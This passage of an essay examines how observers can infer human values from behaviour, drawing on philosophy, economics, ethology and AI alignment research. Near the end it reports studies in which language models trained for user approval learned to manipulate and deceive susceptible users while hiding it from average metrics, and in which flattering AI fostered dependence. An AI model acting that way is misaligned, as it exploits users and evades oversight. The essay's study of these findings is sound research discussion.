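All these methods assume that people's rewards stay the same when their environment changes, or that people in two environments share the same rewards. This is reasonable for an artificial agent in a maze, but hard to accept for anyone who thinks circumstances shape values. Suppose the hunter had a *w* of 0.5 when the racks went up, and years of drying meat alone have reduced it to 0.3. An observer who arrives now sees him keep his meat and concludes that he never cared much about his neighbour. The hunter may also have stopped wanting company at meals because nobody comes any more, which would be an adaptive preference.

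Safron (2019), in *Multilevel Evolutionary Developmental Optimization (MEDO)*, describes how choices can change the preferences behind them. Someone who slightly prefers oranges picks them more often, gets better at choosing ripe ones and so comes to expect more from oranges. If his first apples happened to be bad, he may avoid apples for good and never find out that most are better. His choice of oranges then reflects those early bad apples as much as his taste. Safron also notes that the value of a food depends on what else a person is eating, how hungry he is and what he expects to find tomorrow, so a few observed choices only partly show what he values.

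Comparing different people doesn't avoid the problem. Rice farmers and wheat farmers live in different environments, but a researcher who used that difference to infer the values they share would be assuming that growing rice had not changed anyone's values. Talhelm and Dong wanted to test whether it had.

If researchers watched the hunter in the week after the racks go up, his values would have little time to change. But he might not yet know how well dried meat keeps, and might go on sharing out of caution. A better test would be for a passing trader to offer him 5 units for the surplus on a single day. He could understand the offer at once, and one day's trade would be unlikely to change what he cares about. Researchers could repeat the offer years later to see whether *w* had changed. They would still have to check that he doesn't consider selling meat more shameful than drying it.

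### Telling wants from mistakes

So far the observer has known how the hunter turns his wants into actions, except for one or two parameters such as λ. Real people forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, and nobody has a complete account of how they do it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns, the reward function and the *planner*. The planner includes all of a person's reasoning, biases and mistakes, and turns a reward function into a policy.

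If we know neither a person's reward function (what they value) nor their planner (how they turn those values into actions), any reward function can explain any behaviour, because some planner would always produce that behaviour from it. For example, a hunter who shares food may want his neighbour to eat, or he may want his neighbour to starve but be very bad at choosing actions that would achieve this.

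When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the same behaviour can be.

| What the hunter wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | He acts as he does whatever he wants |
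| To do exactly what he does at each moment | He always takes the action he wants most at that moment |
| To avoid doing exactly what he does at each moment | He always takes the action he wants least at that moment |

The absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible. Any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour also produce it, with hardly any extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each absurd pair can be written by adding only a few lines to a program for the behaviour.

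Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming to prove it, that a sensible explanation has to be longer because it must specify in detail how much of what people do is a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would specify how much of each price offered for chocolate came from the digits and how much from a taste for chocolate. People disagree about how to separate mistakes from preferences. Americans and Indians, for example, have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. So the explanation contains information about whoever separated the two, as well as about the behaviour.

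Even without that argument, we can't use simplicity to tell whether the hunter likes his neighbour. We can change the sensible explanation by reversing everything he wants and having his planner pursue the opposite of whatever he wants. The two reversals cancel, so his behaviour is the same, and the new explanation is only slightly longer.

Seeing what the hunter would do with drying racks doesn't rule out the absurd explanations, because they already account for what he would do in every situation. The circular claim in the LessWrong dispute amounts to accepting the explanation that the hunter wants to do exactly what he does, which would mean that people can never fail to get what they want.

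A critic could reply that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain one part that works like wants and another that works like planning. If so, researchers should look inside the program instead of just measuring its length. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this possibility with a poker game. Alice has a hand that only four tens could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and call because her cards suggest that she will win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he will.

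Alice's choice doesn't show whether she was relying on her cards or on Bob's manner, which is a further reason to ask for a mechanism when explaining values by fit. But to find this out from a human brain, researchers would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

### Assumptions that would help

People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational and which wants are likely.

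A few modest assumptions would exclude the absurd hunters. If the hunter would act differently if he wanted something different, he isn't the man who wants nothing. If he does better than chance in simple and familiar choices, he isn't the man who always gets what he wants least, or the secret enemy of his neighbour. An observer can exclude the man who wants to do exactly what he does only by assuming that some of the hunter's actions are mistakes, such as those he regrets after learning more facts. I find all of these hard to doubt, but they are still assumptions, since regret is also behaviour and could be a mistake too.

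An observer could use evolutionary theory to infer people's values from their behaviour, by assuming that selection shaped how they plan. Their behaviour would then have made sense in ancestral environments, and its present oddities would come from mismatch. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version of this idea. They expect it to be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals, which they think is certainly false. A weaker assumption, that people want the kinds of things that used to lead to surviving children, avoids this objection and fits the model by Samuelson and Swinkels. This assumption makes it very unlikely that a hunter hates eating, but does little to show whether he acts from generosity, pride or fear of a quarrel, because all of these could have helped his ancestors.

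Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who has installed solar panels, who may have done so to protect the environment or to save money. The study used a survey in which 1,376 people helped a Dutch municipality plan its energy policy. Participants divided 100 points among six options, and 876 of them explained at least one choice in writing. When a person's choices suggested one value and the written reasons another, methods that prioritised the reasons came closer to what human judges thought the person valued.

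The judges worked from the same texts and presumably shared the usual assumptions about what they mean. Their agreement shows that the methods can imitate human judgment, not that the judgment is right. Stated reasons can also differ from the real ones, as they may among the Hadza, so they are most useful when they lead to a prediction we can test against people's choices. For example, a household that says it bought solar panels for the environment should be more willing than its neighbours to pay extra for clean electricity when doing so saves no money.

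### What the environment demands and what the animal pursues

Biologists can't ask animals for their reasons, but they can sometimes measure how a way of behaving affects an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. In *Quantitative Ethology* (1981), David McFarland and Alasdair Houston distinguished two functions that researchers might confuse. The environment determines the *cost function*, which describes how much each way of behaving reduces the animal's fitness. The *goal function* is a property of the animal and describes what its behaviour maximises.

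Suppose a bird spends a share *x* of the day feeding in the open and the rest hiding in a hedge. Hiding increases its risk of starving, which lowers its fitness by (1 − *x*)². Feeding exposes it to hawks, which lowers its fitness by *kx*², where *k* is how dangerous the hawks are. Its fitness is highest when *x* = 1/(1 + *k*). The bird knows nothing about fitness, but it behaves as though it were maximising −[(1 − *x*)² + *gx*²], where *g* is how heavily it weighs danger, so it feeds for 1/(1 + *g*) of the day.

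If *k* has been 1 for many generations, birds with a *g* near 1 will have survived best, and a perfectly adapted bird has a *g* of exactly 1. Its goal function is the cost function with the sign reversed. It feeds for half the day, which is also the best it could do. A researcher would get the same answer about how much the bird minds danger by watching the bird or by counting hawks.

If most of the hawks disappear and *k* falls to 1/3, the best plan is to feed for three-quarters of the day, for a loss of 0.25. The bird still feeds for half the day because its *g* hasn't changed, so its loss is about 0.33. If a researcher assumed perfect fit, counting the hawks would lead them to conclude that *g* was 1/3, while watching the bird would lead them to conclude that the hawks were three times as dangerous as they are. They would have to measure both to discover that the bird no longer fits its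 environment.

The bird's caution could also come from bad information. It may weigh danger correctly but mistake pigeons for hawks, and so act as if there were three times the actual danger. McFarland and Houston's goal function describes what the behaviour achieves, so it would be the same whether the bird overestimated the danger or gave it too much weight. Researchers could distinguish the two by letting the bird learn that pigeons are harmless. If it then fed for longer, its caution had come from overestimating the danger rather than from giving it too much weight.

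Behaviour that fits an environment perfectly is also weaker evidence about motives than it seems. A bird that has always lived with the same hawks may behave the same way whether it fears hawks or simply likes spending half the day in the hedge. An animal that can't plan far ahead, like the short-sighted programs that Sorg, Singh and Lewis studied, may even behave as well as it can while pursuing something quite different from fitness.

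A mismatch can therefore reveal values that are hard to see when the fit is good. As long as sex usually led to children, people who wanted sex and people who wanted children would have behaved in much the same way. Contraception lets them behave differently. A couple who use it for ten years show that they want sex for reasons other than having children. They may still want children, since many such couples stop using it when they feel ready to start a family.

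## Which values to infer when circumstances have shaped them

Suppose a hunter's friend could read his values perfectly. Nobody has come to eat with him since he began drying his meat, and he no longer wants company at meals. In deciding whether to invite him, she could go by what he wants now, what he wanted before he began drying meat, or what he would want after a few evenings with guests. His present preference fits his circumstances because it spares him disappointment, but that gives her little reason to leave him alone.

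### Contentment and resignation

The hunter may have an *adaptive preference*, one he has because the alternatives were out of reach. Jon Elster analysed such preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and he doesn't want them. If welfare means getting what one wants, a farmer who fences off the grapes does the fox no harm. Elster took this as an objection to utilitarianism, at least to the form that tells governments to satisfy people's wants, because a government could succeed by getting people to want less.

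Elster objected to only some adjustments. A Stoic who trains himself to live without wealth has decided to change, whereas the fox's wants changed without his noticing, because it is unpleasant to want what one can't have. Elster also separated adaptation from learning. Someone who prefers the country while he lives there and the city once he has moved has adapted to each, but someone who has lived in both and prefers the city wherever he is has probably learned something about them.

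In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows generally had worse access to food and medical care, so Sen thought they had come to accept bad health as normal. He later noted that people in Kerala reported more illness than people in Bihar, a poorer state with lower life expectancy. A government that allocated medical care by these reports would have given too little to the widows and to Bihar.

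These surveys recorded what people believed about their health, not what they wanted. A widow who has never felt well may not know that she is ill, and information alone could change what she asks for. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry region of southern India were badly undernourished and had no reliable clean water, but they did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme told them about alternatives. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

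Another of Nussbaum's cases is harder to explain by ignorance. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for many years while men moved on to better-paid work that women were not allowed to learn. She could see this happening and didn't complain. Nussbaum would judge such preferences against a list of things everyone should be able to have, including health, education and some control over one's surroundings. By this standard, a child who stops wishing she could fly like a bird has made a harmless adjustment, because flying isn't on the list.

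### Whether discounting a preference is disrespectful

A person who is told that her contentment doesn't count may reasonably feel insulted. Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that theorists often mistake a trade-off for a damaged preference. A woman who eats last and least may want food as much as anyone, but need her husband's goodwill to protect her children. Her choice shows that her options are bad. An aid worker who concludes that she can't think for herself will ignore what she knows about her own situation. Uma Narayan described veiled women in Delhi who complained that seclusion limited their education and movement, but who also valued the standing it gave them.

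Elizabeth Barnes made a related objection on behalf of disabled people. In a study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999), just over half of 153 people with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Non-disabled people readily attribute such answers to resignation. But if discontent is taken to show that a life is bad, and contentment that the person has adapted to a bad life, nothing a disabled person could say would be evidence that their life is good. Anyone who calls a preference adaptive therefore needs to say what evidence would show that it isn't.

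Khader's own definition helps with this. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, if the person formed it under bad conditions, and if she would probably give it up under better ones. The last condition is testable. If Jayamma were offered training as a brick moulder, with no risk to her present wage, and still preferred carrying bricks, resignation would be a less likely explanation.

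Better conditions shape preferences too, so a change of mind is weak evidence by itself. Elster's countryman also changes his mind when he moves. Asking people who have lived both ways and can freely return is more informative. If women with clean water would refuse to go back, and women who have lost it still miss it years later, their agreement can't come from adapting to their current conditions. The hunter's friend could invite him for a month and then leave the choice to him. She would need to record his choices, which options he had, what he knew about them and whether he had tried them.

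### Judgement outside familiar situations

People may soon face some options that nobody has tried. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem in December 2018, in posts that LessWrong now lists under *Human-AI Safety*. A program that learned to recognise animals from daylight photographs may label night-time ones almost at random. People can also search for *adversarial examples*, inputs that reliably fool it. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their values in a small range of situations, and AI systems could quickly put them in unfamiliar ones by giving them sudden power, temptations stronger than today's social media, or persuasive arguments for false conclusions. Even an AI that sincerely tried to find out what people liked most might end up searching for the options they were worst at judging.

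One of Dai's examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures who seem to be sentient. The player has to decide whether she may turn it off, whether it helps to save the game first if she never means to run it again, and whether it matters that identical creatures exist in other copies. She would probably give some answer to each question, and an observer could then find a reward function that matched her answers. But the observer could not have predicted those answers from her ordinary life, since many reward functions explain familiar behaviour equally well. Dai also worries that there may have been no definite answers to predict.

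A commenter asked how a person's values could be mistaken about themselves. A program can be wrong about whether a photograph shows a cat, but nothing besides people's values seems to make their values right or wrong. Dai answered tentatively that values may make sense only in a small region of possible situations, and that it seemed wrong to treat people's more or less random responses outside it as their real values. On this view, the player is answering questions on which she has no real values. An observer applying this idea would need to find where the region ends, perhaps by checking whether her answers change with the order of the questions.

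Another reply was that people can reason as well as feel, and their reasoning has worked well in places very unlike those where humans evolved. Dai accepted that friendly discussion might eventually bring people to sound judgements, but thought Nazism and cults showed how far bad arguments could lead them astray first. A third commenter trusted reasoning less than feeling, because someone whose grand theory implies killing a whole class of people may still feel that killing so many is wrong. Dai objected that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience, and later suggested using feeling and reasoning to check each other, with a conflict between them serving as a useful warning. Agreement would be less reassuring, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already want.

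Dai suggested that an AI could aim at what people would conclude if they lived in safe, familiar and supportive surroundings. But people in such surroundings may lack relevant experience. A critic gave the example of Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people until he underwent it himself. Another researcher answered that people could choose to have such experiences, and Dai added that they could wait until they were ready. They would first have to suspect that they were missing something, though, and the women without clean water did not.

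### Evolution as a definition of human values

A theory of how values arose might show where they stop being reliable. The AI alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong as RogerDearnaley took this approach in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (December 2025). He would tell AI systems that human values are evolved adaptations about which outcomes people prefer, including a sense of fairness and a liking for flowers, parks and temperatures around 75°F. People with these values rank human extinction below almost everything else but leave many other outcomes unranked, so societies can settle those differently. If selection made people who grow up in danger care more about their group, that conditional response would be a human value by this definition.

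The theory also explains error as a mismatch between evolved preferences and present circumstances, such as a love of sugar that now leads to diabetes. Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories, and offers the field as a definition of what AI systems should study. Besides people's choices, these systems would have to record how common a preference is, how it develops, which genes contribute to it and what it did for people's ancestors.

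Partiality to kin shows how much the definition leaves open. A mother may want a hospital to give her son the last dose of a drug, although another child needs it more. Dearnaley divides human values into those that serve a person's own kin and the compromises that let unrelated people live together. The mother's wish is of the first kind and the demand for fairness is of the second, so both are human values. When he asks whose well-being an AI should look after, he relies on fairness, which he takes to mean counting every member of the group equally. He extends the group to all of humanity.

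A commenter objected that evolution more likely made people loyal to their tribe, and that concern for everyone is a late and strange development. Dearnaley replied that in a world of global culture and nuclear weapons, thinking of one's tribe as a small group has become maladaptive. This reply makes survival the test for which evolved values need correcting. By the same test, an AI should correct the preference for small families, because it leaves people with fewer descendants, though few couples would want it to.

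He doesn't go that far. Evolutionary theory only helps to identify the hardest cases, where a value is seriously maladaptive and has no easy remedy. To settle them, he would have AI systems ask what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He takes that idea from *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, to which he was offering an alternative.

The definition can also rule out values that people still hold after reflection. Dearnaley thinks giving moral weight to AI systems is a mistake, because moral feelings evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures. A commenter replied that the suffering of any sentient being matters, and that he would not want to lose this conviction even if it were dangerous. Showing him that it is maladaptive gives him no reason to think it false unless he already cares more about survival.

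In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala defines values as mental representations that encode the individual brain's value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of future reward. He thinks preferences are not enough to define values. On his definition, an adoptive mother's love for her son could be a value in the same sense as a birth mother's. Someone who defines values as adaptations would have to call the adoptive mother's love a by-product of caring for kin, or find a separate evolutionary advantage in it.

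### Evolution as a reason to discard values

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) considers the opposite possibility, that a value's evolutionary origin is a reason not to give it to an AI. Street's dilemma applied to values in general, but other philosophers have used evolution to discredit particular ones. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argued in 2012 that evolution undermines egoism but not concern for everyone's good. Dale and Saad don't claim that such arguments succeed, but they think developers have to deal with them because even a doubtful argument can reduce confidence in a value, and a capable AI might discover the argument and act on it.

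Hiding the arguments would probably fail. Their premises are scattered through any large body of text, and an AI that noticed someone had removed the arguments might conclude they were good. Training an AI to accept some of the arguments is also risky. François Jaquet has argued that people favour their own species because of evolved tribal feelings. Dale and Saad warn that an AI that learned to accept his argument might also discard other beliefs with the same origin, perhaps including warranted ones about the importance of friends and family.

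Such an AI would refuse to give the mother's son the last dose, and it might also see no reason why she, rather than a stranger, should sit with him at night. Selection can explain her love for her son as easily as it explains contempt for foreigners, so the origin of the two feelings doesn't show which to keep. It would help to know what happens when people try to live without one of them. Many Israeli kibbutzim once had children sleep in communal houses, away from their parents. Parents pressed to have their children at home, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had given up the practice. This suggests that parental attachment is hard to remove and that most people who tried the alternative did not want it, but it doesn't show who should get the last dose.

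Dale and Saad think an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because accepting a bad argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a dangerous system would not become safe by accepting a good one. They propose a parliament of AI systems that differ in design, training or instructions and can act only with a high level of agreement. In their simplest example, three copies of one language model play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges acts by duties and not only by results) and a defender of common-sense morality. The copies read invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved, then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against is enough to prevent the killing.

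If each member has a 10% chance of accepting a bad argument, and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept it only 0.1% of the time. But three copies of one model learned from the same text. If half of that 10% comes from a weakness they share, all three will accept the argument at least 5% of the time. This is Galton's problem again, and giving the copies different roles to play may not solve it. Members with different designs and training data would be better protected against shared mistakes. The parliament also relies on doing nothing being safe. But at the hospital, if the members can't agree whether kinship matters, neither child will get the drug.

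This approach would require an observer to record how people came to hold a value and whether they would keep it after learning its history. The mother might accept that selection explains her love and still love her son just as much. A man who learned that his suspicion of foreigners had a similar origin might be glad of a reason to drop it.

### Preferences that an assistant changes

An AI assistant that talks to someone every day may change her values while it is still learning what they are. Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) by letting a person's reward function change in response to what the AI does.

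Suppose a woman rates a month of evenings with friends at 6 and a month of evenings watching videos at 4. If an app keeps her at home for the first month, she will come to rate videos at 9. The value of the whole year then depends on which of her ratings the assistant uses.

| Ratings used | A year with friends | A year of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the time | 72 | 103 |
| Hers at the start | 72 | 48 |
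| Hers at the end | 72 | 108 |

An assistant that maximised her satisfaction at the time, or by her final standards, would get her hooked on videos. One that used her original ratings would leave her spending time with her friends. But the numbers could be the same if she had spent the year learning the piano instead, and then many people would want the assistant to encourage her.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the AI should aim at. Each either gave it some reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious. One cautious rule lets the assistant act only if every version of the person would prefer the action to inaction. The woman's original self would reject the year of videos by 48 to 72, but she would reject the piano too. To distinguish the videos from the piano, an observer would have to record her ratings over time, estimate how they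 would have changed without the assistant, and ask her before and after what she thought of the change. Her answers could help because people often regret a habit they can't break, while few regret having learned an instrument.

Later experiments suggest that the danger is real. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest, so an average over all users could have hidden the problem.

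In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Returning to an assistant is therefore poor evidence that it serves someone's values. An observer would learn more by also asking what happened to the relationship.

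### Norms in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two colleagues conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target. They propose that an AI instead follow norms that suit its social role and that the people affected could negotiate and agree on. A good tutor doesn't simply give a pupil whatever he would enjoy most, and a good assistant wouldn't keep a woman from her friends to get higher ratings from her. To infer these norms, an observer would need to record each party's role, what others expect of someone in that role, what conduct they criticise and the reasons they give.

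Two 2025 papers develop this approach. *Full-Stack Alignment*, by Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, extends it from AI systems to institutions, and calls for models of value that distinguish people's lasting values from passing preferences. In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Sydney Levine and colleagues propose that an AI should approximate the agreement the affected people would reach. The AI could use simple rules in familiar cases and think harder about what people would accept in unusual ones. That would help with Dai's problem if people have definite views about the unusual cases, or could form them together.

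Norms also fit the circumstances that produced them. In Assiros, Ian Morris saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife carried a heavy sack. Everyone there knew what to expect of a wife, and she might have agreed to this arrangement if anyone had asked her. Her agreement would mean much more if she could have refused without losing her home or her neighbours' respect. An observer would therefore need to find out what would have happened if she had asked to ride.
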